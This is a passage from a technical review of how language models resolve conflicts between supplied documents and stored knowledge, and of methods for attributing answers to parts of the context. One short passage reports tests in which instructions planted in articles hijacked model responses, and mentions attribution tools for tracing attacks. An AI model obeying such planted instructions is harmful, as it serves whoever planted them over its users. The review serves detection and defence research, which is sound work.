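| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6 | 78.7 | 53.8 |

In a regression, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views cut the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. If the logarithm is natural, one unit is about 2.7 times as many views. The effect for Gemini is no longer statistically significant when replies that match neither answer count as a third outcome. The preprint's discussion section misquotes the table by giving 94.6%, GPT-5.5's rate for the least viewed subjects, as its rate for well-known facts. The section also includes a warning that a false document would almost certainly override those well-known facts.

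Page views are a stand-in for how well a model knows a fact, and Jeripity Venkata did not remove the facts that the models didn't know. Without a document, DeepSeek V3 answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.5, the best of the five, answered 62.0%. Many of the commitments were therefore to wrong answers, and some of those were probably guesses. The gradient may partly reflect the difference between facts a model knows and facts it doesn't, rather than between strong and weak knowledge. Llama's results fit this reading. Given a reminder, it followed the document on 83.0% of the questions it had first answered wrongly and on 56.6% of those it had answered correctly. The other four models showed no significant difference.

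The false answers also varied in plausibility. In one sentence, the director of *Breaking Bad*, a series that began in 2008, was John Farrow, a filmmaker who had died decades earlier. A model that can recall many facts about the series is more likely to detect the mismatch, which would add to the apparent effect of familiarity. Excluding the 60 questions on which Llama had not followed the document when it was presented alone weakened the gradient after commitment but did not remove it.

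The popularity of the subject and the popularity of the false answer can both affect which answer a model gives. When GPT-4 saw one passage for each answer, Xie and colleagues found a memorization ratio of about 80% for the most popular subjects. Longpre and colleagues varied the popularity of the false answer and found that, for answers familiar from training, T5 accepted the false answer more often when it was well known. A test of how often a model keeps to familiar facts when a document contradicts them therefore has to hold the popularity of the false answers constant.

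Facts might also be easier to override when they are less settled. Jeripity Venkata tested this by checking whether models' answers were easier to override on subjects whose Wikidata entries people often edit, and found no effect. But the measure counted edits to the whole entry, and most of the questions were about stable facts such as a film's director.

### Telling the model which source to use

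Jeripity Venkata tested the two instructions on 100 PopQA questions. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it in 100% of the replies that gave one of the two answers. When told to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document in 6.1% of such replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11.8%, Llama 4 Maverick in 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 in 70.8%.

The qualification about replies is an inference from the preprint's rates for each popularity group, which do not average to the overall figures. For GPT-5.5, the group rates correspond to 4, 0 and 1 replies, or 5 in 100, but the overall rate is 6.1%. That matches 5 out of 82, so the overall figure probably omits 18 replies that gave neither answer. The same calculation reproduces the published rate to the last digit for all five models. It also lets us work out what the models did on all 100 questions under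 the own-knowledge instruction.

| Model | Followed the document | Gave the stored answer | Gave neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 |

The closed models did resist the document, but Gemini gave the stored answer less than half the time. Some replies in the last column may be correct answers that the scoring missed, because the program looked for words of at least six characters from each answer and could overlook "Nolan" for Christopher Nolan.

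Under the own-knowledge instruction, the models still followed the document more often when the subject was less popular. DeepSeek V3 followed it on 76.5% of the questions about the least viewed subjects and 39.4% of those about the most viewed. For Llama, the figures were 55.9% and 27.3%. The closed models showed the same pattern, but it rests on very few replies. Claude followed the document in four replies (11.8%) about the least viewed subjects, one (3.0%) about the middle group and none (0.0%) about the most viewed.

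Jeripity Venkata calls the instruction the most powerful variable in the study, which is clear for the closed models. For DeepSeek V3, however, commitment lowered the context-following rate by 43 points, while the instruction lowered it by 29. Leaving out replies that gave neither answer would reduce the drop after commitment to between 24 and 28 points, so the ranking of the two variables for this model depends on whether those replies are counted.

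The own-knowledge instruction both names a source to use and warns that the document may be wrong. Shih and colleagues showed that calling a claim an unverified rumor can be enough to make a small model abandon it. Testing the instruction without the warning would show how much of the effect comes from the choice of source.

### The preprint's account of earlier studies

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* proposes that earlier researchers disagreed because they had studied different situations. It predicts that a document's quality matters most when the document stands alone, and that the model's certainty about the fact matters most when the document competes with an answer already present. When the task names a source, the task should determine which source the model relies on. This is a useful way to sort experiments, and it fits the difference that Xie and colleagues found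 between presenting contradicting passages alone and presenting one passage on each side. However, the claim about document quality rests on the older papers, because Jeripity Venkata used only one kind of false sentence.

The preprint's descriptions of those papers are unreliable. According to the preprint, the seven models tested by Longpre and colleagues ignored the document about 47% of the time on average, but their text gives no such average. The nearest number in it is 47.5%, the share of 40 sampled stray responses that T5 had made up. The preprint also attributes to Xie and colleagues a finding that models follow a single document 96% of the time. This figure is probably 100% minus ChatGPT's memorization ratio of 3.7%, but they measured that ratio with two contradicting passages.

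One of the contradictions that the framework is meant to resolve may not exist. The preprint contrasts "Augenstein et al." with Xie and colleagues on whether models are receptive to outside evidence or biased toward what they already believe. But its reference for "Augenstein et al." gives the preprint number of the paper by Xie and colleagues, who reported both findings. The reference list also credits *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* to "Haokun Zhang et al.", whereas Sun and colleagues list it under Gaotang Li, Yuzhong Chen and Hanghang Tong. These mistakes don't affect the new measurements, but they suggest that nobody had checked the preprint closely. No second team was involved in its data either.

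### Why Sun and colleagues found more failures

GPT-5.5 rarely followed the document when told to use its own knowledge, yet Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 gave its stored answer only 33.7% of the time when a plausible passage contradicted it. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because they counted stored answers as a share of all replies. By that measure, GPT-5.5 scores about 77% rather than 94%. The results for open models largely agree, since Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 score about 40% and 26%, within the range of 11.9% to 48.5% for the five open models that Sun and colleagues tested. The difference of about 43 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 still needs explaining.

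| Design choice | Sun and colleagues | *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.2 and five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3 |
| Choice of facts | Only answers that the model accepted under every wording | No check that the model knew the fact |
| Contradicting answer | A second defensible answer, or an implausible rewrite | A random entity of the same type |
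| Contradicting text | A passage of one or more sentences | One sentence |
| Instruction | Ignore everything given and use your own belief | Use your own knowledge, because the document may be wrong |
| Answer format | Four options, with more than one choice allowed | Free text |
| Scoring | Exact choice of options | Word matching, with unmatched replies apparently left out |

The contradicting answers are the most likely cause. In Sun and colleagues' plausible conflicts, both answers are defensible, so GPT-5.2 may have had some knowledge that supported the passage. A randomly chosen director for a film has no such support and is closer to Sun and colleagues' implausible passages. On those passages, GPT-5.2 scored 71.8, not far from GPT-5.5's 77.

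Passage length could contribute. The bare-answer test by Xie and colleagues suggests that a short contradiction is less likely to change a model's answer when something else supports the stored answer. But some of the contradictions in the other study were also single sentences, and one sentence was enough to change most models' answers when nothing competed with it.

The effect of the answer format is harder to predict. A list of options repeats the passage's answer, but it also shows the stored answer to a model that might not have recalled it on its own. Allowing several choices lowers scores somewhat, but the gap between Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy and its F1 suggests that this affected only about a tenth of its replies, too few to explain a difference of 43 points. GPT-5.5 may also be better than GPT-5.2 at following this kind of instruction, and nobody has run both on the same test.

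An experiment could separate these causes by testing GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and one open model on the same 200 facts, all of which each model can both recall unaided and recognize. It would vary four things: whether the contradiction is random or defensible, whether the passage is one sentence or a paragraph, whether the model chooses from options or answers in free text, and whether the instruction includes the warning about errors. Testing every combination would take 16 versions, or 32 with a matching set that tells the model to use the document. Runs with no passage and with a passage that agrees with the stored answer would supply the baselines. The scoring should record whether each reply follows the document, keeps the stored answer or does neither.

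If the two GPT models differ by about the same amount in all 16 own-knowledge versions, the cause is the model. If both do well with random contradictions and badly with defensible ones, the cause is the choice of facts. The 32 versions require 6,400 calls per model. Jeripity Venkata paid about $110 for 9,970 calls, so the experiment should be affordable even with longer passages.

### Following an instruction or using a source differently

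The large swing between the two instructions may show only that models follow instructions. The model has both answers available in either case, and the instruction determines which one it reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the best evidence for this. It followed the document 96.0% of the time after committing to a different answer, but on only 6 of 100 questions when told to use its own knowledge. It could evidently set the document aside, so its high rate elsewhere looks like a default. The closed models, which probably had more training in following instructions, also showed the largest swings. On this view, the test measures whether models follow instructions about sources, and the result has little bearing on tasks without such instructions, such as summarizing a report or fixing a program.

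Reliance is defined by whether altering the document changes the answer, whatever the reason, which supports the view that source use really changes. Obedience alone also would not explain some of the results. The own-knowledge instruction was the same for every question, but DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick broke it about twice as often on obscure subjects as on famous ones, so the strength of the stored fact affected how much the document influenced them. Commitment also shifted four models' answers without any instruction about which source to use, although announcing that a source disagreed may have worked as a hint.

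These positions are compatible for the closed models, where an instruction to use a source is the obvious cause of the change in reliance. They lead to different predictions for tasks that never mention sources. A tester could give a model the sentence about David Nutter and ask it in one run to summarize the text for a newsletter and in another to proofread it for factual errors. Neither request specifies whether to trust the document, but proofreading for factual errors requires stored knowledge. If the model repeats Nutter's name in the summary and corrects it in the proofreading, its use of the document has changed with the purpose of the task. If it repeats the name in both, although it can name Trikonis when asked directly, the change in reliance reported in the preprint probably depends on telling the model which source to use.

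## Attributing an answer to parts of the context

Planting a contradiction makes it easy to see where an answer came from, but most answers can't be traced this way. A model that summarizes a 30-sentence news article could have drawn on any of the sentences, and all of them may be true. Context attribution divides the input into parts, such as documents, paragraphs, sentences or words, and gives each part an attribution score for how much it contributed to the response.

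*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which finds the parts of the context that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds the parts that support it. The two give different results when a model misreads a page, because the misread sentence caused the resulting statement but nothing on the page supports it. Only contributive attribution measures reliance, since reliance is about what caused the statement.

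### Removing one part at a time

The simplest method applies the definition of reliance to each part in turn. The tester keeps the response that the model has already written, removes one part of the context, and has the model calculate how probable that same response would now be. The leave-one-out score of part i is

LOO_i = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without part i)

Here R is the response, Q the question and C the context. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means removing the part makes the response half as likely. A negative score means the response becomes more likely without the part. Because the response stays the same, random variation in the model's wording doesn't affect the score. The tester needs access to the probabilities the model assigns to a given text, so researchers mostly test these methods on open models.

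With n parts, the method takes n + 1 model calls, one for the full context and one for each removal. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted an average of 165.8 sentences per context in their sample of TyDi QA, a set of questions about whole Wikipedia articles. If each sentence is one part, explaining one answer would take about 167 calls on average. The longest article had 872 sentences.

Removing a sentence can also change what the remaining ones mean. Suppose a context says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. The score for the sentence about Charlie then combines the effect of losing where Charlie lives with the effect of changing who visits San Francisco.

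The most common failure, however, comes from repetition. Suppose two retrieved passages, A and B, both contain the answer to a question.

| Passages in the context | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.9 |
| B only | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Passages A and B each supply the answer, so removing only one of them leaves the answer's probability at 0.9. Leave-one-out therefore gives both passages a score of 0, although together they raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9. A tester who dropped every part with a score of 0 would remove both passages and leave the context without the answer.

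### Averaging over every combination

The Shapley value avoids this result by considering what each part adds to every possible combination of the others. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for games with several players. For context attribution, the players are the parts of the context and the payoff f is the probability of the response. The score of part i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

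The sum covers every set S of parts that excludes i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. The result is the average amount that i adds when the parts enter the context one at a time in a random order.

Passages A and B can be added in either order. If A comes first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, a gain of 0.8, and B then adds nothing. If B comes first, A adds nothing. A's average gain is therefore (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4, and B's is also 0.4. These averages are the passages' Shapley values, which always add up to the full effect of having both passages, in this case 0.8.

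An exact calculation needs the probability for every combination, which takes 2ⁿ model calls, or 64 for six documents and around 10⁵⁰ for the average TyDi QA article. Researchers therefore use exact Shapley values mainly for small sets of documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) defines one for each pair of a retrieved document and a word or word piece of the answer, and *MaxShapley* (2025) uses them as the reference for judging scores that take less computation. For larger sets, testers can sample orders at random. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) finds that leave-one-out is a reasonable way to choose which passages to keep when computation is limited, but that it is less accurate and less robust than Shapley values.

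Shapley values can also fail to distinguish interchangeable passages from indispensable ones. Suppose the answer requires both passages, so that its probability is 0.9 with both and 0.1 otherwise. Each passage adds 0.8 when it comes second and nothing when it comes first, so its Shapley value is 0.4, the same as for each interchangeable passage. Leave-one-out gives 0 to each interchangeable passage and 0.8 to each indispensable one. A tester with enough compute should run both methods, because comparing the results shows whether the parts duplicate or complete each other.

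### Fitting a line to random removals

ContextCite approximates the effect of many combinations without running them all. It works in four steps:

1. It makes random versions of the context, keeping or removing each part with equal probability.
2. For each version, the model calculates the probability p of the original response.
3. It converts each probability to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. It fits a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from the parts present, and uses the weights in that formula as the attribution scores.

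The formula for a version v of the context is

predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where vᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is absent. The fit minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights, a technique called LASSO. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

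In the two-passage example, the tester can run all four combinations and, for simplicity, fit the probabilities directly without a penalty. The average probability is 0.9 when A is present and (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5 when it is absent, so the weight of A is 0.4. The weight of B is the same, and b is 0.3. The fitted line predicts 0.3 with neither passage, 0.7 with one and 1.1 with both. A probability can't be 1.1. This is one reason to use log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. On that scale each passage has a weight of 2.2, so adding it multiplies the predicted odds of the answer by 9.

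The linear fit and the Shapley value agree here but differ when there are more copies. The next table extends the example to more passages, any one of which is enough to raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The linear fit again uses every combination and no penalty.

| Passages containing the answer | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each | Linear fit, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
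| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

A passage makes a difference only when all its other copies are absent, which becomes rare under random removal as the number of copies grows. With five copies of a press release, the linear fit gives each a score of 0.05, which the LASSO penalty could easily reduce to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may fail when many parts contain the same information. They suggest checking the formula's predictions on random removals that were not used to fit it.

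In its lowest-compute setting, ContextCite used 32 random versions, which took about 32 times as much compute as generating the response. The number of versions it needs grows roughly as k log n, where k is the number of parts that matter and n is the total number of parts, so a much longer article requires little extra compute. But it saves no compute on short articles. The news articles in the tests averaged 32.4 sentences, so exact leave-one-out would also have taken about 33 calls.

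ContextCite can also miss an indirect effect. A model given a page with a person's birth year may write "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, which stays in place while ContextCite removes parts of the page. ContextCite may therefore find no source for the age, even though it came indirectly from the page.

### Gradients and attention

Two other kinds of score avoid repeated removals by using quantities from inside the model. A gradient score measures how sensitive the response is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. One version, for part i, is

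Grad_i = Σ_t ‖ ∂ log p(R | Q, C) / ∂e_t ‖

The sum covers the words or word pieces t in the part, e_t is the list of numbers representing each one, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute values. The calculation takes one forward and one backward run through the model, however many parts there are. But changing a part slightly can have little effect even when removing it has a large one. In the two-passage example, slightly weakening A would probably leave the answer near 0.9, so the gradient could miss both passages, as leave-one-out does. This version's score is also never negative, so it can't show whether a part made the response more or less likely.

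Attention scores use the weights with which a model combines information from earlier words when it produces the next one. A model calculates these weights in many separate units, called attention heads, arranged in layers. A simple score averages the weights over all heads and layers, and then adds them up for every pair of a word in the response and a word in the part:

Attn_i = Σ_r Σ_t (average weight from response word r to context word t)

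Averaging attention weights across heads needs no extra model calls, because the model calculates the weights while writing the response. But heads do different jobs, so averaging mixes the useful ones with the rest. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which the small model Phi-3.5-mini listed the distances of a football kicker's three field goals. One head gave high weight to exactly those three distances in the match report, while two others gave high weight to seemingly unrelated text.

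Their method, AT2, therefore learns how much each head should count:

AT2_i = Σ_h θ_h × Attn_{i,h}

Here Attn_{i,h} is the attention that head h gives to part i, and θ_h is a learned coefficient. To find the coefficients, they removed random parts from a set of training examples and chose the values that best predicted the effects. Attributing a new response then requires no removals. They report that AT2 performed about as well as methods that need many removals per response, and was several times faster. But the coefficients are learned from particular examples, so a tester who compares two tasks should check that they predict the effects of removals equally well on both.

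*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends this idea to regions of an image. In a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, each region has 1,152 attention values, and an estimator uses them to predict the effect of blocking that region. The estimator learned only from cases where the model answered correctly, so it may be less reliable for explaining mistakes.

### Checking the scores

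A score that claims to measure influence has to predict what happens when the tester removes something. The first check, the top-k drop, removes the k highest-scoring parts together:

D_k = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without the top k parts)

If one method's top five parts cause a larger drop than another's, the first method has found more influential parts. The second check, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), tests the whole set of scores. The tester makes m random versions of the context, predicts the effect of each by adding up the scores of the parts it keeps, and compares the predictions with the actual probabilities:

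LDS = ρ(actual probabilities, predicted effects)

The symbol ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated.

In the two-passage example, the top-1 drop is 0 for every method, because removing either passage alone changes nothing. The top-2 drop is log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2. A tester who checked only the top part would conclude that the context had no influence. The LDS, however, distinguishes the methods. A score of 0.4 for each passage predicts effects of 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 for the four combinations, which gives a rank correlation of 0.82 with the actual probabilities. Leave-one-out predicts the same effect for all four, so it provides no ranking.

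Cohen-Wang and colleagues used both checks in their 2024 tests. They took up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA, HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles to summarize. Two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, wrote the responses. The researchers scored each sentence of a response separately and averaged the results. With 32 random versions, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, averaged attention, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning, and more versions improved it further. Averaged attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a test on only one model could have made it look either good or bad.

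They also planted instructions in articles to hijack the response, and report that ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. Two of the test sets were small, with 20 and 22 examples. In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text, so the method had apparently found the real cause.

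### Faster approximations

Most of the later work tries to reduce the number of model calls or the computation each one takes. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) approximates leave-one-out with several shortcuts. One is to reuse the model's calculations for the opening text that two versions of a context share. This halves the work in theory and gave a speedup of about 1.6 times in practice.

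Another shortcut is to score whole paragraphs first, then score sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs. An article with ten paragraphs of ten sentences would normally need 100 removals. Scoring the ten paragraphs and then the 20 sentences in the top two takes 30, and the last 20 use a much shorter text. On HotpotQA, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences separately.

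The largest speedup comes from using a smaller model of the same family to calculate how likely the large model's response would be with each part of the context removed. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. Combining the shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out.

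Liu and colleagues tested only question answering with supplied documents. They expected the results to indicate performance on other tasks because other tasks can be phrased as questions. That assumption is risky for a study of task dependence. If the small model uses an article differently from the large one when summarizing, a difference between tasks could come from using the small model in place of the large one. The shortcuts also fail, as leave-one-out does, when information is repeated. If two paragraphs contain the same answer, both can score near zero in the first round, and the method then discards them.

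Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, identify important context sentences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Their method needs no gradients, further training or fitted formula. Shapley values and similar methods are too slow or inaccurate for long contexts, so *TracLLM* (2025) introduces a different way to search them for the text that led to an output, for instance after an attack. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention weights for the same purpose and reports better results than earlier methods.

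*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method with a mathematical guarantee, which the other shortcuts lack. The method assigns each part of the context a masking level from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully masked from the model's attention). The leave-one-out value of part i is the response's log-probability when part i is at 1 and all the others are at 0. The method expands this value as a Taylor series around the full context, with terms for the slope, the curvature and so on. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all the parts at once. To estimate the later terms, the method varies all the masking levels together in random directions and measures how the slopes change. It then computes the exact values for the few parts where the predicted errors are largest.

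The number of model evaluations needed for an error proportional to ε grows as

√log(1/ε) / ε

This expression does not depend on the number of parts, so a long context needs no more evaluations than a short one. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better than this rate. The guarantee assumes stability, which requires the terms of the series to shrink quickly. Each evaluation also takes more computation than an ordinary call, because it calculates several orders of derivatives.

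They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B with 12 short paragraphs, one of which said that a ceramic coating turns blue when heated. They evaluated that paragraph exactly and estimated the other 11. The terms shrank over the four orders they measured, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those from an earlier sketching method with the same budget. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that removing each of the 12 paragraphs directly might have been faster. The result is promising for long contexts, but nobody has yet shown that stability holds in long contexts. Even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out would give both passages in the earlier example a score of 0.

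### An independent comparison

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared four methods on the same datasets. One of them, TokenShapley, combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar words and works from the model's internal representations. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Method | TyDiQA, top-1 drop | TyDiQA, top-5 drop | TyDiQA, LDS | CNN/Daily Mail, top-1 drop | CNN/Daily Mail, top-5 drop | CNN/Daily Mail, LDS |
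|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64.23 | 126.62 | 0.97 | 52.79 | 155.77 | 0.94 |
| AttriBoT | 38.94 | 51.57 | 0.88 | 52.48 | 141.15 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 17.26 | 51.80 | 0.64 | 42.76 | 136.30 | 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | 11.24 | 47.29 | 0.39 | 6.80 | 37.63 | 0.26 |

ContextCite does best here, but the comparison between methods has a problem. Exact leave-one-out finds the single part whose removal causes the largest drop, so no method can beat it on the top-1 drop. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, yet its figure on TyDiQA is far below ContextCite's. With Qwen3-8B the order reverses, at 99.75 for AttriBoT and 61.66 for ContextCite. Either the approximations failed badly in some cases or the methods scored different responses or parts. Figures are safer to compare within a row than between rows.

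Trinh and colleagues also object to the checks. The top-1 drop closely resembles what leave-one-out calculates, and the LDS resembles what ContextCite fits, so each check favors methods built in the same way. This matters for finding the text that supports an answer, because a supporting passage can score low when the model could have stated the fact without it. It matters less for measuring reliance, where the goal is to predict the effect of removals.

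### Comparing two tasks

A drop of 60 on one task and 50 on another can't be compared directly, because the log-probability of a response is the sum over all its words and so depends on its length. Testers can compare shares instead. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, used an attribution percentage:

AP(S) = 100 × (sum of scores for the parts in S) / (sum of scores for the whole input)

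They studied translation from English, where the German or French gender of a pronoun such as "it" may depend on a noun in an earlier sentence. Because attribution methods often disagree, they used two, one based on removal and one that traces contributions through the model's layers. With both methods, the earlier noun received its smallest shares of the attribution in EuroLLM-9B and TowerInstruct 7B, the best translators of the five models they analyzed this way.

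Their other experiments show how an effect of the alteration can be mistaken for an effect of the task. Replacing the earlier sentences with sentences from another document barely affected overall translation quality, while replacing only the relevant noun with one of a different gender lowered pronoun accuracy by 5 to 10 points. The two tests differed in both task and alteration, and a noun of the wrong gender misleads a model in a way that an unrelated sentence may not.

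They also ran both tests with random text and with no context, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives the results for TowerInstruct 13B. COMET is an automatic score for translation quality.

| Context | German, COMET | German, pronoun accuracy | French, COMET | French, pronoun accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6 | 32.2 | 86.4 | 40.4 |
| None | 85.1 | 30.8 | 86.2 | 35.1 |
| Random text | 84.8 | 21.8 | 86.0 | 14.1 |

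Random text lowered German pronoun accuracy by about 10 points, but leaving out the context lowered it by only 1.4. So most of the larger drop came from the random text disrupting the model, not from losing useful information. French shows the same pattern, with drops of about 26 and 5 points. The two tests used different texts and metrics, so even the no-context results can't show that reliance on context depends on the task.

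Trinh and colleagues' removal results allow a similar comparison between answering questions and summarizing. Dividing the top-1 drop by the top-5 drop shows how concentrated the model's reliance is in one part.

| Model and method | TyDiQA | HotpotQA | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ContextCite | 51% | 48% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, ContextCite | 51% | 49% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, ContextCite | 73% | 66% | 34% |
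| Llama-3-8B, AttriBoT | 76% | 73% | 37% |
| Llama-3-8B, TracLLM | 33% | 69% | 31% |

With ContextCite and Llama-3-8B, the top part accounts for about half of the top-5 drop on TyDiQA (64.23 of 126.62) and about a third on CNN/Daily Mail (52.79 of 155.77). The difference is in the same direction for the two Qwen models and for AttriBoT. With TracLLM, however, the shares on the two datasets are almost equal. TracLLM's top part on TyDiQA causes a much smaller drop than ContextCite's, so TracLLM probably ranked the most influential sentence too low. Because the share depends on the quality of the ranking as well as the model's behavior, the difference between datasets is not enough to conclude that models rely on one sentence to answer a question and on several to write a summary.

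Response length could produce the rest of the difference. Suppose a summary has three sentences, each depends entirely on a different sentence of the article, and removing any one of those article sentences lowers the log-probability of the summary by 50. The top-1 drop is 50 and the top-5 drop is 150, so the share is a third. A one-sentence answer that depends on one sentence of the article has a share of 100%. The summary looks less concentrated only because it has more sentences, since each of them also relies on one source. Three sentences is a realistic length, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked for summaries of up to three sentences on this dataset. Dividing the drops by the number of words wouldn't help, because the length cancels out of the ratio. The tester has to score each sentence of the response separately or compare responses of the same length.

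The number of parts also matters. In the 2024 samples, TyDi QA contexts averaged 165.8 sentences and CNN/Daily Mail contexts averaged 32.4, so the top five sentences made up about 3% of a TyDi QA context and 15% of a CNN/Daily Mail context. A long encyclopedia article may also repeat a fact more often than a short news story, which changes the effect of removing one sentence. Context length is probably not the whole explanation, since HotpotQA contexts averaged only 42 sentences and their shares are close to TyDi QA's in the ContextCite rows. But the datasets also contain different texts, and showing task dependence requires the same content in both tasks.

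A proper test would use one set of articles, say 200 with 30 sentences each. The model would answer a factual question about each article in one sentence and, in a separate run, summarize the article in one sentence of about the same length. The tester would divide each article into sentences the same way for both tasks and calculate exact leave-one-out scores. The top-1 and top-5 drops should be reported as shares of the drop from removing the whole article, because a summary may depend on more than five sentences. Wording each request two ways would show how much the shares vary when the task stays the same. Each response would take 33 scoring calls: one with the full article, 30 with one sentence removed, one without the top five sentences and one without the article. Two tasks with two wordings each make four requests per article, so the full test would take 26,400 scoring calls, none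 of which generates new text.

If the shares differ clearly more between tasks than between wordings, the task has changed how the model relies on the article. As a further check, one could calculate the scores for a single response sentence that suits both requests under each request, so that only the request differs.

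## Separating what the context supplied from what the model already knew

A sentence that supports an answer can get a leave-one-out score of zero if another passage contains the same fact. The second copy can also be in the model's parameters, where a tester can't remove it. Trinh and colleagues designed their comparison of attribution methods around this case.

### A supporting passage with a score near zero

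Their example concerns pandas, a Python library for working with tables of data. One sentence of the supplied documentation correctly states that `df.append()` works in pandas 1.x. The model may have learned this in training. If so, it would give the same answer without the sentence. The table illustrates the leave-one-out scores with invented probabilities.

| Sentence in the context | Probability of the answer with it | Probability without it | Leave-one-out score |
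|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the answer, and the model knows the fact | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Supports the answer, and the model doesn't know the fact | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 |
| Irrelevant to the question | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The score is nearly the same for the supporting sentence the model already knew and the irrelevant one. Trinh and colleagues separate the effect of a passage's text on the response from the role of the knowledge it contains. These are the same when the model has no other source for the fact. In the pandas case, the answer depends on the knowledge in the text, but the text itself has almost no effect.

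Trinh and colleagues point out that removing a passage from the context doesn't remove the same information from the model's parameters, so the score depends on the model as well as the passage. A low score can therefore mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the parameters already contain its information. Even if a low score is right in the second case, because the model didn't need the passage, someone who assumes the passage is irrelevant may delete evidence that a reader needs to check the answer. Trinh and colleagues see the same danger in SelfCite, which uses scores of this kind as a reward to train models to cite their sources.

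The reply is convincing for citations, but the objection is correct for reliance, because removing the sentence didn't change the answer. However, a tester can also edit the sentence, for example to say that the command doesn't work in pandas 1.x. If the model's answer then changes, the model was using the sentence even though it could have answered without it, and removal alone would have missed this.

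### Putting known material into the parameters

To control what the models knew, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which means they continued training them on a chosen set of documents. Their test set, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The context for each question combines three passages from the fine-tuning documents with three from documents left out of the fine-tuning. GPT-4o rated the passages for relevance. After the selected passages were shuffled, GPT-4o smoothed them into a single text while keeping track of where each segment came from.

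The fine-tuning had a large effect on recall. With no context, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

Ranking consistency measures how far an attribution method ranks the segments in the same order before and after fine-tuning. It gives most weight to the top of the ranking:

consistency = ½A₁ + ¼A₂ + ⅛A₃ + …

Here A₁ is 1 if both rankings put the same segment first and 0 otherwise, A₂ is the fraction of their top two segments they share, and so on. Identical rankings score about 1. Two unrelated rankings of six segments would average between 0.31 and 0.33, a baseline calculated here from the formula.

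| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
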